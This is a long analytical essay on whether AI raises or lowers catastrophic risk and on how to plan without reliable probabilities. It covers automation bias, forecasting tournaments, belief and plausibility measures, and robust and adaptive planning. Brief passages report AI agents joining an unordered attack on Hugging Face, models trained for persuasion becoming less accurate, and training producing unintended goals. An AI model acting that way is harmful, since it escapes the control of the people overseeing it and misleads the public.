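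The possible savings are larger. If industries everywhere adopted AI applications that already exist, such as software that runs factories, buildings and power grids more efficiently, the IEA estimated that emissions in 2035 would be 1,400 million tonnes lower, roughly 5% of the energy sector's total. On these figures AI would break even if the world achieved about a fifth of those savings, or just over a third in the fast-growth case. (Data centres also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, so this overstates AI's share of the cost.)

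Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic, estimating savings of 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 from electricity, food and road transport. They assumed that AI would speed up the spread of clean technologies such as electric cars and meat substitutes, but that spread also depends on prices and tastes. The IEA stressed that even its own, smaller savings are not guaranteed. People may also use more energy services if these become cheaper, or drive further if self-driving cars make commuting pleasant.

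I find it plausible that AI will reduce emissions on balance, but not by enough to change the risk of catastrophic warming much. A 5% cut would help, but most of the necessary reductions would still have to be made.

### Trusting the machine too much

Even good tools can lead to bad decisions through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 45%, so expertise gave some protection but not enough.

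Relying on AI can also erode people's skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain the drop. If the effect is real, it is worrying for people who handle emergencies. A doctor can recover her skill by practising on the next patient, but an official who relies on AI to interpret nuclear warnings may never get a real case to practise on.

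AI can also damage the public judgement that a response to a catastrophe depends on. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A hostile government could use such a model to spread fears about a vaccine. A health ministry could also use one to answer those fears. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that a conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

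*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes how such failures could reinforce one another. Leaders most want help with the hardest problems, where incomplete information and results that take years to appear also make errors hard to detect. If an AI's advice sounds convincing and nobody sees it fail, trust in it may grow without good reason. Organisations may then use the AI more and check it less, their staff may lose the ability to judge its advice, and other organisations may copy what looks like a success.

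Pilditch saw no positive evidence that AI reasoned better than people under uncertainty. The forecasting results now provide such evidence for short-range questions, but they may make the trap worse. A minister who has seen an AI beat the experts on dozens of four-month forecasts has good reason to trust its next one, but much less reason to trust what it predicts about the effects of a 30-year climate policy. The AI will give both answers in the same confident tone, so its tone won't help her tell which one to trust.

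Shared advice can also lead many governments to make the same mistake at once. Suppose five governments each consult a separate adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, a majority of the governments will be wrong at once in fewer than 1% of cases. If all five instead consult one AI model with the same error rate, they will all be wrong in 10% of cases. Yang and Sandberg likewise report that groups tend to perform worse when their members' views are highly correlated.

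### When advice isn't what is missing

Better advice often doesn't lead to better action, although much of the above assumes that it would. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for the province of Valencia early in the morning. The regional government didn't send an alert to people's phones until just after eight in the evening, when the water had already trapped many of them. The floods killed more than 220 people. A perfect forecast the day before might have helped, but officials already had about 12 hours to act.

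American intelligence agencies had a similar experience with an internal prediction market they started in 2010. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found its forecasts more accurate than those in the agencies' own reports, though they had to convert the reports' verbal judgements into numbers, which may have put the reports at a disadvantage. The agencies closed the market in 2020. Analysts had few incentives to take part, and policymakers were used to reading reports. AI forecasts are far cheaper than the market was, but cost doesn't seem to be why people didn't use it.

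Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise this problem. They recommend work on interfaces, on the reputation of tools and on preparing institutions to adopt them, and they expect these to matter more than the AI for some tools. Such work could shorten the delay between a warning and a decision, but it would do less to reduce the time needed to build things. The IEA reports that a new power line takes four to eight years to complete in advanced economies. AI can draft the planning documents in an afternoon, but landowners still have a right to object and workers still have to put up the pylons.

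A lack of funding can cause even longer delays. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. Twenty years later astronomers had found fewer than half. They have long known that an infrared space telescope would speed up the search. A team first proposed one to NASA in 2006, and NASA now plans to launch it no earlier than September 2027.

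## Why are the effects so hard to predict?

Cognition-amplifying technologies could raise or lower most catastrophic risks, and nobody has shown which effect will be larger. Better evidence would remove some causes of this uncertainty, but at least one would remain however much people collected.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people know, and scientists cannot predict their own future results. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. In a speech in September 1933, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought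 of the nuclear chain reaction, which nobody had thought of when Rutherford spoke.

Popper's argument applies only to the content of discoveries, so people can still forecast how fast a field will move or what computing will cost. In 2023, someone could have correctly guessed from past trends that AI would soon handle programming tasks that take people hours. But she could not have inferred from that guess whether a cheap recipe for a deadly pathogen exists, and catastrophic risk often depends on questions like that one.

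People can't predict exactly what a mind more intelligent than their own would do. When the novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent hero, the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

People can sometimes predict what a more capable system will achieve without predicting how. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves, but she can predict that it will win, because she knows it is designed to win. People might be unable to predict either the actions of a superintelligent AI system or their result, since training can produce goals that nobody intended.

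### Forecasts that change the outcome

People respond to forecasts and can change the outcome, whereas an asteroid follows the same path whatever astronomers say. A warning that an epidemic will kill 100,000 people may lead to precautions that hold the number to 10,000, making the forecaster look like an alarmist. A forecast can also help cause what it describes. If a government hears that a rival will soon have a decisive lead in AI, it may cut safety testing to keep up, which makes a dangerous race more likely.

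In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for people's reactions. Suppose a danger carries a 10% risk when everyone ignores it, and officials respond to warnings so that

actual risk = 10% − (announced risk ÷ 2)

If the forecaster announces a 10% risk, officials react and the risk falls to 5%, so her forecast is wrong. She would be right if she announced 6.7%, because their reaction would then lower the risk to 6.7%. But to find that number she has to know how officials will react, which may be harder to judge than the original danger. She could instead forecast what would happen under each possible response. Only the forecast for the response officials choose can be checked against what happens, so it's hard to find out whether she is good at making these forecasts.

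### Effects that nearly cancel

When a technology has large opposing effects on risk, it is hard to predict even whether the total will rise or fall. Suppose AI multiplies the threat of an engineered pandemic by between 1.5 and 3, while better detection and vaccines divide society's vulnerability by between 1.5 and 3. The total risk could then be anywhere from half to double its current level. In this invented example, analysts know each effect to within a factor of two, which is far more precise than their estimates can be at present.

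When a technology increases a threat and reduces vulnerability by similar amounts, even fairly precise estimates may not show whether total risk rises or falls. If the threat doubles and vulnerability falls by a factor of 1.9, total risk rises by about 5%, and an error of just over 5% in either figure would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The direction is much easier to predict where one effect clearly dominates. For example, AI that finds asteroids in old photographs creates almost no new danger of an impact, so it lowers that risk, even if nobody can say exactly by how much.

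### Few precedents and many combinations

Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers, for example, use accidents involving similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2024) argues that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

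Scientists can predict an event that has no precedent if they understand what causes it. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that devastated the whole planet, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate the energy of a large one. There is no comparable theory of how governments and companies will handle powerful AI.

A short historical record can be almost as unhelpful as none for estimating risk. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly chance of such use had been constant, 81 years without it would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance anywhere from almost zero to about 3.6%. A yearly chance of 3.6% compounds to more than 97% over a century. That uncertainty helps explain why the estimates of nuclear-war risk that Willis and colleagues collected vary so widely.

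Willis and colleagues also name interactions among hazards as one of four main causes of change in global catastrophic risk. Six hazards form 15 pairs, but specialists usually study the hazards separately. Suppose a war and a pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening in some period, and civilisation can survive either one but not both. The chance of collapse is 1% if the two are independent and 10% if they always occur together. The risk of collapse can therefore differ tenfold even when the probability of each hazard is known exactly.

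AI could add to these links because it affects many fields at once. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that governments created separate treaties and institutions for nuclear, chemical and other dangers. An AI system that weakens cybersecurity could affect laboratories and military networks in the same week, but the officials responsible for each may rarely speak to each other.

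### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some experts do produce very small, precise-looking probabilities of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why these can be misleading. A calculation gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. The full risk also has to include the chance of a mistake:

full risk = *e* × (1 − *f*) + *g* × *f*

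Here *e* is the calculated risk, *f* is the chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and *g* is the risk if it does. If *e* is one in a billion, *f* is one in 1,000, and *g* is one in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of *f* × *g*, or one in ten million, which is 100 times the calculated risk.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Full risk |
|---|---|---|---|
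| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10.01% |

The second row is Ord and colleagues' example. The third uses a figure from the debate over whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist named Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Once we allow for a possible flaw, that figure gives the same full risk as one in a billion.

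The chance of a serious flaw in the experts' work may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Other researchers found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes. Risk calculations can also go wrong more fundamentally if the model leaves out something important or the underlying theory doesn't apply.

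Although a hidden flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so correcting for the flaw nearly always raises it. A second, independent argument can bring the estimate back down. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both fail only once in a million cases, and the full risk in the first row returns to roughly one in a billion.

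The formula doesn't supply a value for *g*, and nobody can calculate the risk if the best available theory is wrong. The formula is most useful as a warning against relying on a single reassuring calculation. As the last row shows, it makes little difference for AI, where published estimates are often 1% or more. A more basic problem with those estimates is that few of them come from a calculation anyone could check.

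### A tournament on the end of the world

Without such calculations, researchers can still ask people with good judgement for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They made forecasts, argued about them and received rewards for persuading one another.

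The two groups still disagreed widely after months of discussion, and few people changed their minds. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

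By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
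| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts made better forecasts than the superforecasters about AI but worse ones about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. One explanation for both results is that the experts generally expected faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

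The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that continued existing trends. Such formulas do well when most questions concern slow trends or unlikely events. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the formula that continued trends.

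### Why the scores didn't settle the dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about extinction, everyone else could have given their view more weight.

The short-range questions about AI also tested only part of the disagreement. A superforecaster who was wrong about the Mathematical Olympiad has good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but she may still think that people will keep it under control, and a maths score cannot show whether she is right about that.

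Waiting for the outcome doesn't help much either. Suppose that in 2022 an observer thought the estimates of 3% and 0.38% equally likely to be correct, and spread each risk evenly over the years to 2100. After ten years without extinction, she should still give the higher estimate a 49.9% chance of being correct, because extinction in any given decade is unlikely under both estimates.

A long record of forecasts on other subjects wouldn't show whether someone estimates very small risks accurately, because the Brier score penalises errors about rare events so lightly. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it exactly, but the second never reports less than 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. A judge using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure of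 the first scoring better. A logarithmic scoring rule would reduce this to about a hundred million.

### The 2026 panel

The institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A chart that shows only each expert's best guess would therefore leave out about half of the variation.

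The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

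In 2022, the superforecasters expected progress later than the experts did, but they now expect some of it sooner. They thought AI would probably complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Since the previous summer, both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040, the superforecasters more than the experts.

Even these revised forecasts soon looked cautious. The survey asked forecasters to estimate the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This continues the pattern from 2022, though one fast result doesn't show that the forecasts for 2050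 are wrong.

The question about general intelligence also asks people to predict the panel's own opinion, and their answers are easy to misread as predictions about AI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report on the panel after making an error involving a question of this type.

### Three views of what AI is

New evidence may not lead people to agree if they have different views of what kind of technology AI is. After workshops with more than 300 participants, the Federation of American Scientists divided opinion into three broad views.

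| View | Who or what acts | Usual comparisons | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | People who promote, fund and use AI | Cryptocurrencies and earlier bursts of enthusiasm for AI | Fraud, wasted investment and tools that don't work |
| Normal technology | People and institutions working with AI | Steam power and electricity | Unreliable systems, misplaced trust and dangerous abilities in more hands |
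| Autonomous power | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Evolution, pandemics and unfamiliar forms of intelligence | Loss of control and extreme concentration of power |

Many people combine parts of these views, and the federation doesn't estimate how common each one is. The mirage view is that AI is mostly an illusion and that its investors will lose money. AI's recent results make the first claim hard to believe, but the second could still be true, since many investors lost fortunes on railways even though railways worked.

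The federation finds six sources of disagreement. People disagree about whether AI can be an actor at all. They also study different things. One person may study a model's test scores while another studies a hospital that tried to use it. People choose different historical comparisons and expect different speeds of change. Some want to see real harm before they accept a danger, while others fear that such proof would come too late. People also mean different things by safety. An engineer may think of accidents, a security officer of attackers, and an AI researcher of systems with the wrong goals.

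The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, strengthens two opposing views of AI. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology can see it as a failure by OpenAI to isolate and supervise its software. Someone who expects AI to gain autonomous power can see an early case of AI acting for itself, because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody ordered. Both readings fit the known facts, so the attack may leave the two views as far apart as before.

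Disagreement about AI would shrink if the different views made conflicting predictions that people could soon check. The normal-technology view implies that even very capable AI will take decades to transform most industries, because organisations change slowly. If, by the early 2030s, large companies had run for years with almost no human staff, that would be strong evidence against this view. It's much harder to think of a safe way to test whether people can control a superintelligent system.

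### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because no reference class or tested theory supports them. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and researchers. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the release of downloadable AI models, must give those people reasons they can examine, and not just a forecaster's hunch.

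They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also encourages high estimates, because forecasters who give an event no chance receive an infinite penalty if it happens. An unsure forecaster is therefore safer choosing a number near the top of her range. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the biases are, and experts who build AI for a living may have motives to understate the danger.

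Willis and colleagues give two reasons for caution about numerical estimates. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, and that likelihood depends on decisions people haven't made yet. The risk of nuclear war also depends on future decisions, and it can change rapidly when leaders change course.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, but that people have to work with them whenever they can't avoid a choice. People can't avoid a choice about AI, because doing nothing is also a choice. Price adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

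Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold weather on its seals. NASA's management aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough guess was close and the official figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. But those engineers knew the machine and had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI.

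Price also considers the objection that his principle would rule out any action for which someone could imagine a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. He replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case because it relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Price is right that decisions imply something about probabilities, but they often imply very little. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would completely prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Judged by average losses, it is worth buying if the disaster has more than a one in 10,000 chance of happening. A government that buys it doesn't have to decide whether the chance is 1% or 10%. The dispute over numbers matters most for expensive measures, where some credible estimates would justify the cost and others wouldn't. (Planners can also use decision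 rules that need no probabilities.)

Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the study of existential risk for building contested values into its terms. They point out that under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable civilisation that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Two people could expect the same future and still give very different probabilities of an existential catastrophe, because only one of them regards that future as a disaster.

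### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes two further measures from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

He explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides can have a star, so the plausibility is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you assume instead that each hidden side is equally likely to have a star or not, it is 5/12, or 42%. The two probabilities differ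 only because of the assumptions about the hidden sides, which belief and plausibility don't need.

Lohn applies this to a study in which one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. He splits each view into the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and what the person doesn't know. The probability is the evidence for a catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against. The table gives one split that would produce each group's figure.

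| | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but in this example the two groups have equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Lohn invented the divisions, and he thinks the real groups probably also differed in belief. The concerned forecasters pointed out that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. Still, the example shows what a policymaker could learn by also asking, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

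The method becomes less reliable when analysts combine several experts. Suppose two independent experts hold beliefs of 15% and 20% that a catastrophe will happen. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown, their combined belief is 32%, because each adds new evidence. If they instead assign the remainder to no catastrophe, only 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, of their combined evidence agrees on a catastrophe, and 29% is contradictory. One standard rule discards the contradictory share and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 4.2%. Another counts that share as ignorance, which leaves belief at 3% but raises plausibility to 32%.

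Lohn acknowledges that these rules can produce strange results and that people would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. Forecasters also have much more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. The die example makes the method look more exact than it is. An expert who says she lacks 99.8% of the relevant evidence about AI is guessing too, because she can't count what is still unknown the way she could count a die's hidden sides. Belief and plausibility are therefore more useful for finding out why people disagree than for measuring the risk.

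### Putting a price on imagined disasters

All these measures apply only to events that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Its method is meant to move events from the third group into the second, and then to estimate how likely and costly they are.

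Writers first describe possible disasters in detail, including what causes them and what might stop them. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and the losses for each scenario. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new scenarios. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

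The simplest version of the calculation multiplies how often each kind of event happens by its average cost. Suppose that familiar AI accidents happen once every two years and cost $1 billion each, for an average of $0.5 billion a year. If writers then imagine a $2 trillion disaster and underwriters give it a one in 1,000 chance each year, it adds $2 billion a year. An analyst who looked only at past accidents would have missed four-fifths of the expected loss. (These figures are invented.)

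Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, and there is a good psychological reason to do so. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer version of the same story, although added detail can never make a story more likely. A writer who has spent a month on a disaster scenario may find it far too convincing. With separate underwriters, the method could reduce exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. So far, the support for it comes mainly from a mathematical model. The underwriters would also face the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe, of having to estimate the probability of something with no precedent.

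The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such a method could identify the right kind of disaster. In 1914, almost two decades before Rutherford's "moonshine" speech, H. G. Wells published a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, which Szilard read in 1932. But an underwriter who read the novel when it came out would have had no sensible way to price the risk.

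## How can plans be made without reliable probabilities?

Planners who can't say how likely a catastrophe is can still ask what would make their plan fail. Since the 1990s, engineers and policy analysts have developed methods based on that question. They look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, argue that such methods are needed under what they call deep uncertainty, when the people making a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. AI policy has all three problems. Even if everyone accepted the same probability of losing control of AI, they could still disagree about how much prosperity to give up to avoid it.

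### Finding the futures that break a plan

Lempert and colleagues work at RAND, where they developed a method called robust decision making. It starts with four lists:

- levers, the actions that planners could take now
- uncertainties, the facts and events outside their control
- measures, the standards by which different people would judge the results
- models, the possible ways in which actions and events lead to results.

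A computer then simulates each plan in hundreds to millions of futures, and software searches the results for conditions that the failures share. The planners repair the plan, and the computer looks for futures in which the new version fails. The planners stop when they can accept the remaining failures. The method leaves the search for failures to the computer because people are good at inventing plans but often ignore inconvenient facts.

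*Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), describes an early example. David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. Their model simulated many energy users whose choices affected the economy and one another. Some inputs were well known, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. For others, such as the effect of energy prices on growth, Robalino and Lempert had only a range. There were far too many possible combinations of input values to run them all, so an algorithm chose 1,611 to represent the rest.

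Robalino and Lempert scored each policy by its regret, the gap between what it yielded in a given future and what the best available policy would have yielded there. They found that adding the subsidy could beat the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and either the new technologies became more productive as their use grew or people learned about them by adopting them. A government could use this result to see what it would have to believe to favour the subsidy, even if it didn't know how likely those conditions were.

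Lempert and colleagues later tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Every policy fixed in advance did badly in some futures. Setting an environmental target and adjusting policy to meet it worked better, but could be ruinous in futures where the target was very expensive. They then added a safety valve, which relaxes the target if costs pass a limit. This version did well in most futures by four standards of success. Finally, they asked RAND experts to invent surprises and tested the plan against those too.

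They presented this as a demonstration and made no policy recommendations. The method's weak point is that the simulated futures have to include something close to what eventually happens. If every model leaves out the same important mechanism, running more simulations won't reveal it.

### Listing what a plan takes for granted

Assumption-based planning is a simpler method that needs no computer. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and published it in 1993. Planners list the assumptions an existing plan depends on, then identify which could fail within the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they look for a signpost, which is an observation chosen in advance that would indicate the assumption was failing. They also look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

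Suppose a government's plan against engineered pandemics assumes that the most capable AI models stay on their developers' computers. The time downloadable models take to match the best private ones would be a useful signpost. Better security against theft would be a shaping action. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would be a hedge, because it can still stop an attacker who has downloaded a model.

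The method requires few resources and works on plans that nobody could simulate. But planners can only list assumptions they notice, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to write down. Before 2020, for example, many pandemic plans were designed for influenza, but the next pandemic came from a coronavirus.

### Deciding in advance when to change course

A plan that changes as evidence arrives can cope with more futures than a fixed one. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), an open-access book edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, presents several methods for designing such plans and lessons from using them. One of the methods is adaptive pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out in 2013.

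Planners begin by estimating the conditions under which each possible action would stop being good enough. A sea wall, for instance, might work until the water has risen by 60 centimetres. They then work out which actions could follow it, and draw the possible sequences as a map that looks like a railway network. They choose a first step that leaves good routes open, along with signposts to watch and a trigger for switching. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the next action:

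trigger level = failure level − (rate of change × time needed to act)

If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, the water will rise 24 centimetres before the barrier is ready. If the new barrier is needed by the time the rise reaches 60 centimetres, work has to start at 36. If the sea rises twice as fast, work has to start at 12. An adaptive plan therefore still requires some prediction, but only of how fast conditions will change during the time it takes to respond.

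London's flood defences are a well-known example of such planning in practice. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, adopted a plan for the Thames estuary in 2012. Its planners had considered a worst case in which the highest water levels rose by 2.7 metres by 2100, far more than they thought likely. They planned to maintain and raise the existing defences instead of building for that case, put off choosing a replacement for the Thames Barrier, and set aside land that later options might need. They also chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and scheduled regular reviews.

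After the first ten-year review, the agency updated the plan in 2023 to require defences upstream of the barrier to be raised by 2050, 15 years earlier than in the original. The agency did not have to start again, because the plan already provided for earlier action. This is good evidence that an organisation can keep watching its signposts for a decade and act on them. Nobody can judge until much later in the century whether London will be safer or spend less than it would have under another plan. Mogensen and Thorstad likewise note that studies of robust decision making have examined how people use and perceive its tools, but that its long-run results haven't happened yet.

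AI would leave much less time between trigger and failure. If the length of cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, it will grow about 34-fold in the two years a government might need to pass a law after a trigger. At that speed, a signpost is useful only if officials have already prepared the response, perhaps by passing a law whose measures take effect when the trigger is reached.

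### One decision under three rules

Planners with a set of futures and policies still need a rule for choosing a policy. The table gives invented payoffs for three AI policies in three futures, based on the views of AI as a mirage, a normal technology or an autonomous power. Higher numbers are better. The safeguards include triggers for slowing down.

| Policy | Mirage | Normal | Autonomous | Worst result | Largest regret |
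|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | −5 | 100 | −400 | −400 | 380 |
| Safeguards with triggers | −10 | 80 | −100 | −100 | 80 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 100 |

A planner who compares only the worst results chooses the halt, because −20 is better than −100 or −400. This is the most cautious rule, and it ignores the 100 points the planner gives up by halting if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

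A planner who wants the smallest maximum regret chooses the safeguards. In the autonomous future, the halt has the best result, −20, so full speed has a regret of 380 and the safeguards have a regret of 80. In the normal future, full speed has the best result, 100, so the halt has a regret of 100. The safeguards are never more than 80 points behind the best policy, though they aren't the best in any of the three futures.

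The usual rule in economics is to choose the highest expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Suppose everyone agrees that the mirage has a probability of 20%, and *p* is the probability of the autonomous future. Then

full speed = 79 − 500*p*

safeguards = 62 − 180*p*

halt = −20*p*

Full speed is best if *p* is below about 5%, the safeguards are best if it is between about 5% and 39%, and the halt is best above that. Someone who puts *p* at 10% and someone who puts it at 30% should therefore both choose the safeguards.

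The limits also depend on values. Cremer and Kemp criticise expected-value arguments in the study of existential risk, partly because many of them assume that the future could hold enormous numbers of happy people. Suppose someone counted those people and changed full speed's loss from −400 to −40,000, leaving the rest of the table the same. Full speed would then be best only if *p* were below about 0.04%, a limit more than a hundred times lower, with no new evidence about AI.

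### When an unwanted option changes the choice

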